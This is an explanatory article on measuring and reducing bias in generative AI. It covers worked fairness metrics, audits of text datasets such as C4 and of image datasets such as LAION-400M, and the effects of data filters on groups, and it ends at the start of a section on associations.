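# Bias Mitigation in Generative AI: Dataset Auditing, Re-weighting, Re-sampling and Fairness Metrics

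## What bias means in a generative model and where it can be changed

A generative model, such as a chatbot or image generator, is a program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a very large collection of examples. Bias in such a model is a pattern in its output that misdescribes or disadvantages people based on a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race, age, religion or disability on which unequal treatment raises a legal or ethical concern. Much of this bias comes from the training examples, in which some groups are scarce and others appear mainly in certain roles. Bias mitigation means measuring these patterns and reducing them by changing the data, the model, or the software around the model.

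### How a model learns a distribution

Take an invented dataset of 1,000 captioned images, each showing one engineer or one nurse.

| | Engineers | Nurses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Women | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Suppose the captions read "an engineer at his desk" 400 times and "an engineer at her desk" 100 times, and a developer trains a language model on them. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to lower a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "his" the probability q and "her" the probability 1 − q, its average loss on that word is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 0.8, where it equals 0.50, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5. Training therefore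 pushes the model towards the 80/20 split in the data, whether that split reflects the profession or only the photographs that somebody collected. Image generators use other losses, which have much the same tendency.

When a user asks for an engineer, the software draws a sample from what the model has learned. *Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (2026) describes an idealised case in which 75% of 20 training images show men, and repeated requests for "an engineer" return men in the same proportion. This case leaves out bias amplification, where the output is more skewed than the comparable training data. A sampling setting can cause amplification without any change to the data or the parameters. Many language models run at a "temperature" below 1, which favours likely words. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability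 and rescales the results to sum to 1, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06.

This is one reason developers cannot get the output share they want simply by setting the same share in the training data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. They write that matching those rates in the training data is not enough, and that no current training method achieves the result.

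Most older fairness research concentrated on classifiers, which take a record of an actual person and issue one decision, such as whether to lend. The applicant has an age and a sex before the model runs, and the right answer often emerges later, when the loan is repaid or goes bad. An engineer invented by a generative model has no age or sex beforehand, and no later outcome shows whether the model was right. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single generated character is an error, because there is no true identity to get wrong. One picture of a male engineer is therefore unobjectionable, though there may be a problem if only three of 1,000 pictures show women. An evaluator has to sample a generator many times and judge the distribution. When an employer asks a chatbot to pick between two applicants, however, the chatbot is acting as a classifier,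 and fairness metrics for decisions apply to it.

### Portrayal, allocation and quality of service

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harms of bias into representational, allocational and quality-of-service harms.

Representational harm concerns how groups are portrayed, such as when they are stereotyped, insulted or left out. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Google's image generator Imagen was asked for clip art of a manager talking to a secretary, and it drew the managers as men and the secretaries as women. The model is now old, but the example is clear because the prompt didn't mention anyone's sex. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a system produces from its effect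 on people. Counting how many managers are drawn as men measures only what the system produces, so the harm still has to be inferred.

Allocational harm is unequal access to resources and opportunities such as jobs, credit and housing. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave ten released language models a job vacancy and two candidate profiles and asked which candidate to call back for interview. They varied one profile's name to signal race and sex, and its graduation date to signal age, across 76 occupations. All ten models chose older candidates less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Switching models would not have helped much, because at least nine of the ten models chose the candidate less than half the time for 20.1% of the older profiles, against 14.5% of the younger ones. The profiles were structured summaries rather than full résumés, so the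 exact figures may not carry over to real hiring. The models also tended to favour Black and female candidates, which suggests that bias in a current model need not follow the traditional stereotype.

The third kind, quality-of-service harm, arises when a model works less well for some users. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real writing requests, many originally in Chinese, produced English versions at controlled levels of fluency, and scored the answers of 34 models. Each one-step drop in an aspect of fluency, on a four-step scale, lowered answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. A model ten times larger scores about 0.21 points higher, so a user with weaker English gets answers like those of a noticeably smaller model. Another language model did the scoring, and it agreed only moderately with human scores (a correlation of 0.55). Fluency is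 not itself a protected attribute, though it is clearly related to national origin.

The boundaries between these categories are not firm. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) notes that work on generative systems often classifies quality of service as a representational harm. Treating it as a separate category is useful because each category needs a different measurement: counts of who appears and how, selection rates, or scores for answer quality.

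### Representation bias and association bias

Two quantities describe the imbalance in a dataset, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues define both. Representation bias is the largest gap, over all groups, between a group's actual share p and its target share π:

representation bias = max over groups k of |π_k − p_k|

In the engineers-and-nurses dataset men make up 0.6 and women 0.4. Against a target of 0.5 each, the representation bias is 0.10.

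Association bias measures a link between a group and something else in the data, here an occupation. It is the largest difference between the rate at which a label appears with a group and the rate at which it appears without that group:

association bias = max over groups k and labels r of |P(label r | in group k) − P(label r | not in group k)|

Of the 600 men, 400 are engineers, so P(engineer | man) = 0.667. Of the 400 women, 100 are engineers, so P(engineer | woman) = 0.25. The gap is 0.417. For nurses the gap is the same size but reversed, since P(nurse | man) = 0.333 and P(nurse | woman) = 0.75.

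Correcting one of these biases does not correct the other. Suppose a developer adds 200 pictures of women in the existing proportions, 50 engineers and 150 nurses. The dataset now holds 600 men and 600 women, so its representation bias is zero. But P(engineer | woman) is 150/600, still 0.25, so the association bias is unchanged.

Representation bias and association bias also respond differently to training. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions but doesn't generate anything. Using balanced data only in the last tenth of training shifted representation bias heavily, while association bias changed gradually as the total time spent on balanced data increased.

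Neither number measures bias until someone chooses a target distribution, meaning the group shares that the data or output ought to have. With a 60/40 target, the representation bias above falls from 0.10 to zero without any change to the images. The choice is easy to miss for association bias because its formula contains no π, but treating the gap as a fault assumes a target in which occupation is independent of sex. A researcher simulating a workforce where 66.7% of the men and 25% of the women are engineers would want a gap of 0.417.

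The size of a measured bias, and sometimes its direction, depends on the standard of comparison. Zheng and colleagues asked each of six leading models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women hold 33.0% of such posts and make up 49.8% of residents, and an equal split would give them 50%. The model at 77% therefore over-represents women by 44.0, 27.2 or 27.0 percentage points. A model that produced 40% women would over-represent them by the first standard and under-represent them by the other two.

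Zheng and colleagues defend the resident population as the target for prompts of this kind. Because the prompt is for an invented person in a named place, the people whose inclusion matters are those who live there. They argue that schooling, hiring and discrimination shape who currently holds a job, so copying job-holders' shares needs a separate purpose, such as simulating the workforce. Giving every category an equal share has a different problem, because splitting one category in two increases the total share its members receive. The argument for residents is reasonable, but it depends on a premise about whose representation matters, and its proponents admit that others may reject that premise. They also don't call every departure from the target unfair. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) leaves the choice of target open and requires only that evaluators declare it and report how closely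 the output matches it. This seems like a minimum, since readers can't check a bias figure without knowing its target.

### The stages of production and who controls them

The organisations that can intervene are the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which puts it to use, for example in a recruitment service or a help desk. Deployers often use the model through a paid interface that gives no access to its parameters.

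| Stage | What happens | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The developer gathers text and images, mostly from the web | Developer |
| Filtering | Software discards duplicates and material it scores as poor or offensive | Developer |
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict the remaining data | Developer |
| Post-training | Example answers and human ratings shape the model's behaviour | Developer; also a deployer with access to the parameters or a fine-tuning service |
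| System instructions | Standing text, added to every conversation, directs the model within a product | Developer and deployer |
| Use | People write requests and act on the output | Deployer and users |

Skews enter when training data is collected and filtered. Ziems and colleagues report that these steps tend to over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. Filters can remove as much as 90% of the raw text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the choice of filter can greatly affect whose writing stays in the dataset.

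It is hard to predict how filtering training documents will affect bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They used pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent, and measured how often a model favoured the stereotyped version. Keeping only the top-ranked 10% of documents raised that rate by 3.70 percentage points for one body of text and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

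The same study found that in a small version of the open model OLMo 2, stereotyped preferences rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, as general language ability was forming, and then levelled off. The preferences were stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the training objective, because a model that learns which words go together will learn these pairings too. Post-training left the overall scores roughly unchanged, and Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective mitigation has to happen during pretraining.

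The hiring experiment complicates that conclusion. Bone and colleagues tested ten models before and after post-training. The later versions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to call back older candidates, with eight of the ten models shifting in that direction. Saved copies of one model suggest that the shift came from fine-tuning on example answers. Both findings can be true, because preferring one written sentence to another is different from choosing between two applicants. A developer who tests only sentence preferences could miss a bias that post-training has added to hiring choices.

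System instructions and surrounding software come last and are the easiest to change. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 returned mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. Biderman and colleagues object that this changed the pictures but left the model's bias intact. Still, users see the output of the whole system. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Position* that fairness is partly a property of the deployed system, including its filters and refusal rules, because a filter that refuses requests about some groups more often than others creates a disparity even if the underlying model stays the same.

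Developers can change the data, but most deployers can change only the instructions, the surrounding software and the choice of model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a general-purpose model may take on the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for those who develop a system or place it on the market.

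Raman and colleagues also doubt that developers could resolve bias before deployment, even with full control of the data. A model altered so that it never produces racist language may be useless for finding the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home. Whether an association is harmful depends on how the model is used, and the deployer is usually the one who knows that. They therefore ask developers to study and disclose how their training choices affect bias, and deployers to test the system on the people and tasks it serves.

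## Auditing text data: who is mentioned and who wrote it

A dataset audit measures which groups appear in a dataset, how often and in what contexts. Web text, unlike a lender's records, has no column for attributes such as age, so an auditor has to work out from the words which groups are present. The auditor must also separate the people a document mentions from the person who wrote it, since a newspaper can publish many articles about refugees without having a refugee on its staff. Word counts help measure which groups are mentioned. Evidence about the writers comes from dialect, language, location and what website owners say about themselves.

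*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the fuller audits of which groups a dataset mentions. The researchers wrote software that counts mentions of groups and flags stereotypes, then filters and rewrites sentences to reduce both stereotyping and uneven representation. They ran it on Small Heap, a dataset of 50 million tokens (words and pieces of words) from news sites, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit.

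### Choosing groups and building word lists

The auditor starts by choosing protected attributes and dividing each into groups. Görge and colleagues used gender (female and male), age (young, middle-aged and old) and religion (Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism). They recognise non-binary genders but used two groups because it was practical and allowed comparison with earlier work. Their counts therefore do not measure how often the text mentions non-binary people, Sikhs or atheists.

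Each group then needs a list of words that refer to its members. Görge and colleagues set six criteria for a word.

| Criterion | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| It names the group or a member of the group | Animal terms such as "cow" for female |
| It is linguistically correct | Misspellings |
| It belongs to only one group within the attribute | "Parent" for middle-aged people |
| It carries no stereotyped association | "Nurse" for women, "peaceful" for Buddhists |
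| It is simple | "Male developer", which the software would count twice |
| It is not a proper name | "Jordan", which may be a man or a woman |

The researchers asked the language model GPT-4.1 15 times for 300 words per group. Removing duplicates left 1,154 female and 1,358 male words. They dropped words that never occurred in Small Heap, kept the most frequent, and had one person check the remaining 324 pairs, which left 142. Frequency worked poorly for religion because the most common candidates included "community" for Christianity, so the researchers instead took the first 100 words GPT-4.1 produced.

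The final lists are uneven, with 53 words for Christianity and 18 for Buddhism, and 83 for young people and 19 for the middle-aged. This had little effect on the imbalance score described below. When the researchers cut each age list to its 19 most frequent words, the score changed by only 0.0083. For gender, the score had almost stopped changing by 30 words per list. A stable score doesn't prove that a list is right, however, because the score would be just as stable if one of the most common words were ambiguous, or if writers mostly referred to a group by words missing from the list.

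Names are one large omission. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) counts names instead, by matching text in samples of the Common Crawl archive against 10.8 million entries for people in the Wikidata database. An average sample of about 103,000 documents contained 128,000 matches, 79% of them to men. This method can detect a mention of a politician only by surname, but it covers only people prominent enough to have an entry.

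### Counting mentions and computing a score

Görge and colleagues summarise their counts with the Demographic Representation score, or DR. If c_i is the number of mentions of group i, C is the total number of mentions and M is the number of groups, then:

DR = ½ × Σ |c_i / C − 1/M|

DR is the total variation distance between the observed shares and equal shares. If every caption in the engineers-and-nurses dataset contains one gendered word, there are 600 male and 400 female mentions, and DR = ½ × (|0.6 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.5|) = 0.10. A tenth of all mentions would have to change from male to female to make the shares equal.

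The score ranges from 0 to 1 − 1/M. It is highest when one group has every mention. That group's gap is then 1 − 1/M, and each of the other M − 1 groups has a gap of 1/M. The gaps add up to 2 × (1 − 1/M), and the score is half that sum. The paper gives the upper limit as 1/M, which is correct only for two groups, and its own scores for age and religion exceed 1/M.

| Attribute in Small Heap | Largest group's share of mentions | DR | Maximum | DR ÷ maximum |
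|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male, 71.6% | 0.216 | 0.500 | 0.43 |
| Age | Young, 68.9% | 0.355 | 0.667 | 0.53 |
| Religion | Christianity, 60.9% | 0.409 | 0.800 | 0.51 |

Religion has the highest raw score, but age is slightly more unbalanced when each score is divided by its maximum. All three scores measure distance from equal shares. For religion, that means a fifth of mentions for each of the five religions, which is an odd target for English text. An auditor can replace 1/M with any other target share.

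With two groups, DR equals the representation bias defined earlier, which is the largest single gap. With more groups, the two can differ. If four groups have shares of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the largest gap from equality is 0.15, but DR is 0.30 because it adds the gaps for both groups above their target.

DR doesn't show which group is mentioned more, so readers also need the counts. It also counts words, though readers may assume it counts people. Suppose the captions for men are "a man at his desk" and those for women are "a worker at her desk". Each man is now counted twice ("man" and "his") and each woman once ("her"), so the 600 men account for 1,200 mentions and the 400 women for 400. DR rises from 0.10 to 0.25 even though the pictures are the same.

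### Examining associations and stereotypes

The next step is to count which other words appear near each group's words. A common measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

In the invented dataset, women make up 0.4 of the images, engineers 0.5 and women engineers 0.1. If gender and occupation were independent, women engineers would make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The PMI is therefore log₂(0.1/0.2) = −1, meaning the pair occurs half as often as expected. The PMI for men and engineers is +0.42. PMI is unreliable for rare words because a single chance pairing can produce a very high value.

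An auditor can also count favourable and unfavourable words in text that mentions a group. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* for C4, a widely used dataset filtered from the April 2019 Common Crawl. Of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs containing "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of sources can change an association even when the number of mentions stays the same.

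Nearby words are not enough to tell a stereotype from a sentence that criticises one, so Görge and colleagues use two language models. The smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B, checks every sentence that contains a word from the lists and flags those that might express a stereotype. The larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, labels features of the flagged sentences, such as how far they generalise and whether the description is favourable. A regression model converts these labels into a score from 0 to 1, and the software removes sentences that score above a cut-off.

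On simple benchmark sentences, the first step alone agreed with the reference labels 93.4% of the time. On 134 sentences from Small Heap, its accuracy was 68.7%, and the two steps together reached 79.9%. The 79.9% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers report the cut-off that worked best on those same sentences. The detector also misses stereotypes that span two sentences, as in "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers", because the second sentence contains no word from the lists.

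Görge and colleagues accept a high rate of false alarms, reasoning that losing some extra sentences does little harm. That argument is less convincing for groups that are rarely mentioned. The detector removed 7.8% of the sentences that mentioned a religion, compared with 2.6% of those that mentioned a gender, and the collection had only 377 mentions of Buddhism.

### Estimating who wrote the text

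Dodge and colleagues considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to determine the identity of each document's author, so they estimated dialect instead. They used a model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had trained in 2016 on 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. The model gives each document a probability of being African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or something else, and the auditor uses the most likely label. By this measure, 97.8% of the documents in C4 were White-aligned English and 0.07% were African American English.

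These labels are often wrong outside Twitter. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, the paper's term for the dialect, to read C4 documents that the model had labelled as such. The model was wrong more often when it was more confident. The readers saw features of the dialect in 44.7% of documents to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and the names of musicians such as Lil Wayne.

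Server location is another partial clue to who wrote a page. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% of the pages they sampled were hosted in the United States. For every 100 pages hosted there, there were 3.4 in India and 0.03 in Nigeria, though both countries have many millions of English speakers. But a Nigerian business may rent a server in Virginia, so these figures probably understate how much Nigerians wrote.

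For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected website owners' descriptions of themselves from the "about" pages of 10.3 million sites and used software to extract places, occupations and interests. This identified a country for 63.2% of the sites, compared with about 10% using web address endings such as ".uk". In a hand check, the country labels were 91.0% accurate. They did not try to extract race or gender, because people state these less often on such pages and the risk of error is higher. The method excludes sites without an "about" page.

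Developers also use software to estimate a document's language, usually to keep only English. C4 includes a page only if the software estimates at least a 99% probability that it is in English. Lucy and colleagues found that names of products, people and places outside the main English-speaking countries, or a translation of the text on the same page, can lower that probability.

### Checking a sample and reporting

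Because all of these labels contain errors, an auditor should read a random sample of the matched text to find false matches and another of the unmatched text to find omissions. The first sample can be used to correct a count. For example, Deas and colleagues' hand checks cover about 60,000 documents in C4 that the dialect model gave a probability of at least 0.5. Applying the share that readers confirmed in each probability band to all the documents in that band gives an estimate of about 25,000 with features of the dialect, or 42%. Estimating how many such documents the model missed would require the second kind of sample.

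At least two people should label the sample separately, because their agreement indicates how far the result is a matter of opinion. Kappa measures this agreement and is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Deas and colleagues' readers reached a kappa of 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written a text but −0.02 on whether the text was stereotypical, so an average of the stereotype ratings means little.

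The audit report should give the groups, full word lists, raw counts, target shares, score and error rates so that others can repeat the audit. Dodge and colleagues ask for documentation of where the text came from, what it contains, and what the filters removed. The removed text is easy to omit because it is no longer in the dataset.

### What filters remove

C4's developers discarded every page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues compared copies of the corpus with and without this step. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, against 6.2% of White-aligned ones. About 31% of the discarded documents fell into largely sexual topics, and the rest included pages on medicine, law and politics. Among identity terms, words for sexual orientation such as "lesbian" and "gay"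 were the most strongly associated with removal, as measured by pointwise mutual information.

Deas and colleagues later published similar results. The blocklist cut the number of documents labelled African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole collection shrank by 8%. Both teams used the same dialect model, so its errors affect both results. Some of the removed documents were probably song lyrics or lists of search terms, so the share of ordinary prose by Black writers that was removed could be higher or lower than 42%.

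Besides using blocklists, developers discard pages that score low on a quality classifier, which rates each page by its resemblance to a reference collection such as Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages with several such classifiers. One classifier with a reference mix like GPT-3's removed 33% of pages from home inspectors. When they kept only the top 10%, it retained 38% of pages from news correspondents. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored lower on average, though the relationship was small. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe.

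Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations. Lucy and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. They also unexpectedly found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its national income.

A classifier can disadvantage a group without any reference to people. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes one that learned to treat length as a sign of quality because its reference texts happened to be shorter than the web pages they were compared with. If one group's pages tend to be longer or shorter than another's, a filter like this will change the groups' shares of the data.

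Audits from 2025 and 2026 show that the problem persists in newer corpora, although the direction of the bias depends on the filter. In each of 12 open collections, Deas and colleagues labelled between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents as African American Language. The lowest figure came from FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, and the highest from RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering. Of the 16 filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove text in this dialect than text in White Mainstream English.

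Keeping more of the text would not by itself give a fair picture of how people speak. Deas and colleagues' readers judged that 51% of the C4 documents in which they recognised the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were marketing posts in which companies imitated the dialect.

*SLAyiNG* (2025), a paper on a dataset of queer slang, examines a model trained on Dolma, another open corpus. The model was worse at predicting slang terms whose example sentences had low quality scores, but its performance had no significant relationship with toxicity scores. This suggests that quality filters may account for more of the missing slang than toxicity filters, which attract more suspicion.

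Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures show that the choice of filter can matter a lot. They tested seven filters on sentences and documents that named people, and grouped those people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
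| Quality classifier (Wikipedia reference) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier (web text reference) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The list of sexual words and the toxicity classifier removed a larger share of the women, but the two quality classifiers removed a larger share of the men and far more text overall. Their conclusion that filtering affects women most therefore holds only for the first two filters. Women made up 21.5% of the named people before filtering. If mentions disappear at the rates in the table, the sexual-word list lowers that share to about 21.2%, while the stricter quality classifier raises it to about 24.7%. An audit of the word list alone would find a small decrease in women's share and miss the larger increase from the quality classifier.

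Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on sentences that mention gender. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. These rates don't give the chance that a filter removes a sentence, because they leave out the sentences that no filter flagged. For example, the filters might flag 100 of 1,000 sentences about one group, 77 of them through the word list, and 200 of 1,000 about another, 97 of them through the list. The list's rates would be 77% and 48.5%, but the second group would lose twice as many sentences to the four filters combined.

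Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences from the study and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the share of false alarms across the web may well differ.

Outsiders can audit only open data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers had not released the code for their filters. The reports for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not describe whether or how the developers filtered harmful text.

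### Whether counts predict what a model does

There is some evidence that the skews found in an audit also appear in the model. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotyped preferences were stronger where the words occurred together more often. Dodge and colleagues tested a model derived from one trained on C4, using 294,000 multiple-choice questions about 15 ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab", which matched the direction of the skew in the word counts. However, this is only one pair of groups, and the researchers chose it because the model treated the two so differently.

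Soetan (2026) reached a different result in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*. ClinicalBERT, which was trained on the records of one American hospital, predicts hidden words in medical notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from those records, inserted descriptions such as "Black male" or "White female", and recorded the probability the model gave to words such as "refused" and "requested". He compared each probability with the one for a White man, then checked whether the difference ran in the same direction as the difference in how often the word appeared in notes about patients of each race.

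Of 32 statistically significant differences in the model's probabilities, 21 (65.6%) contradicted the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "requested" occurs 8.46 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about Black patients and 4.49 times in notes about White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black men than for White men. Soetan concludes that most of the bias originated in the model, and that rebalancing the training data is therefore unlikely to be enough.

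The study's design cannot support so strong a conclusion. Its frequencies cover everything written about patients of a given race, and most of that text need not mention race. The model, however, is responding to the words "Black male" in a particular sentence. A fairer comparison would count how often "requested" appears in similar sentences that contain those words. Without that count, model behavior that seems to contradict the data may still come from it.

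The comparison also ignores the size of the differences. If the frequencies had no effect on the model, about half of the 32 results would disagree with them by chance, and 21 or more would disagree about one time in 18. The paper's tables list only 17 of the 32 results. Sixteen of those have a corresponding frequency, and 13 of the 16 contradict it, but five of the 13 rest on differences of less than 0.25 occurrences per 10,000 tokens. Some of the samples also look very small. Every frequency for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000, which is what a sample of about 2,400 tokens would produce. In a sample of that size, "agitated" would have occurred once.

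The result shows that a word's overall frequency in documents about a group can be a poor guide to what a model predicts when a sentence names that group. The test covered one older model and a short list of words, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. To find out whether the data caused the bias, a researcher would have to change the notes, retrain the model and repeat the test.

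## Auditing image data: who is shown and with what

Many captions in web datasets omit the people in the image. Most are alt-text, the short descriptions that website owners attach to pictures for screen readers and search engines. A photograph of six men, for example, may have the caption "Quarterly planning meeting". An image audit therefore uses software to find each person and record how that person looks.

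*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) did this for an entire web-scale dataset. LAION-400M is a public list of about 400 million image links and captions from Common Crawl, and developers have used it to train open versions of CLIP. Because links expire, the researchers worked with the 375.7 million images they could download by September 2022.

### Detecting and labelling people

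The object detector YOLO11 drew a box around each person it found. The researchers accepted uncertain detections because they could discard false ones later but would never count a person the detector missed. In a hand check of 200 images, the boxes were correct in 82.5%, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% lacked a box for at least one person. In tests on two other datasets, detection rates differed only slightly between men and women and between skin tones, and the differences were in opposite directions in the two datasets.

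The researchers then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels. They chose this limit by shrinking 1,286 pictures of people whose gender human annotators had labelled. Below 30 pixels, the software's labels matched the human labels less than 90% of the time. The limit left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images and excluded most people far from the camera.

To label gender, Girrbach and colleagues ran three models that answer questions about images (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) on a sample of three million boxes. Each model labelled each box "female", "male", "mixed" (both in one box) or "unclear". For each label, the researchers selected 25,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, relaxing this rule for the rare "mixed" label. They trained a smaller classifier on most of these boxes and used it to label all 199.9 million.

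The researchers added a step for race, which they divided into seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. For each category, they searched the captions for country names and related terms and took a million boxes from the matching images. They kept a box only if all three models assigned it the category that the caption suggested. They kept 33.5% of the boxes in the Black category but only 2.7% in the Latino category. The classifier therefore learned to identify Latino people from a small and probably unrepresentative set of faces.

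### How far to trust the labels

On boxes set aside for testing, the gender classifier was 97.2% accurate and the race classifier 87.3%. These figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy because the test boxes also came from the set on which the models agreed, which leaves out many of the hard cases. On two datasets with human labels, the gender classifier scored 95% and 90%.

A better check is to compare the classifier's labels with human ones. Two annotators each labelled 648 images, spread across the classifier's gender and race labels. The classifier never labelled someone a man when the annotators had chosen "woman", or the reverse. It did sometimes infer a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the annotators had chosen "unclear".

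For race, the average kappa between the classifier and the annotators was 0.638, and the kappa between the two annotators was 0.654. The formula for kappa uses the observed agreement p_o and the agreement p_e expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If all eight labels (the seven categories and "unclear") were equally common, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and the two kappas would correspond to agreement on about 68% and 70% of images.

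The classifier disagrees with a person about as often as two people disagree with each other, which is good evidence that it reproduces how people perceive race in photographs. A better classifier could hardly score much better on this measure, because people don't agree on the right answer. But the comparison cannot show how the people in the pictures identify themselves, because nobody asked them and annotators can share misconceptions.

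Even when kappa is good, the errors may not cancel out. The annotators and the classifier often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. These errors distort the counts of small groups most. White people account for about 56 million boxes, so if the classifier labelled 2% of them Latino, it would add 1.1 million false entries to a category that covers only a small fraction of the dataset. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the totals. The classifier also labelled White people "unclear" more often than people in other groups, so the true White share is probably higher than measured.

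### Inferring gender and race from appearance

Girrbach and colleagues use the terms "perceived gender" and "perceived race/ethnicity" because a photograph shows only appearance. In their results, words such as "men" and "Black people" refer to people the software labelled that way.

Labelling people this way can misgender them, and offering only male and female leaves non-binary people out of the count. The researchers considered adding a non-binary label, but decided that neither annotators nor current models could apply it usefully from a picture. The race categories are also inconsistent, since "Black" and "White" refer to skin colour, "East Asian" to geography and "Latino" to ethnicity. Once software has applied such categories to 200 million boxes, later users may mistake them for facts about the people shown. The labels and classifiers could also help someone build a surveillance or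 profiling system.

Girrbach and colleagues defend labelling people by appearance. They argue that models already learn stereotypes from appearance, and that those stereotypes can't be traced to the data without such labels. They report only group statistics. The bounding boxes and captions are public, but they release the gender and race labels and the classifiers only on request and under terms of use.

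Their argument is a convincing case for publishing group totals but a weaker one for distributing a race label for each person, although other researchers need those labels to check the totals. An organisation that commissions its own pictures can avoid much of the problem by asking the people in them how they identify. Another option is to record skin tone on a fixed scale, as some test datasets do. This describes something visible without making a claim about ancestry, but it can't show how a dataset portrays, say, Middle Eastern people.

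### Who appears in LAION-400M

About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Men therefore make up about 54.5% of the boxes labelled male or female, a representation bias of 0.045 against an equal target. Only 17% of the images show both men and women. Because captions describe whole images, a model usually trains on captions paired with people of one gender, which makes it easy to learn which words go with which gender.

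White people appear in about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The classifier marked race as unclear in more than half of all boxes, so White people make up more than 56% of the boxes that have a race label.

The researchers also counted country names in the captions. China appeared most often, with 1.78 million images, but only about 24% of those contained a detected person, compared with 36% for the United States. A country can therefore appear often in a dataset mainly because of images of its products or buildings. The United States and India had almost the same number of images with people, about 600,000 each, although India has roughly four times the population.

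Girrbach and colleagues ran the same classifiers on CC12M, a smaller web dataset, and found a similar make-up with a somewhat larger White share. The skew is therefore not unique to LAION-400M.

### What groups appear with

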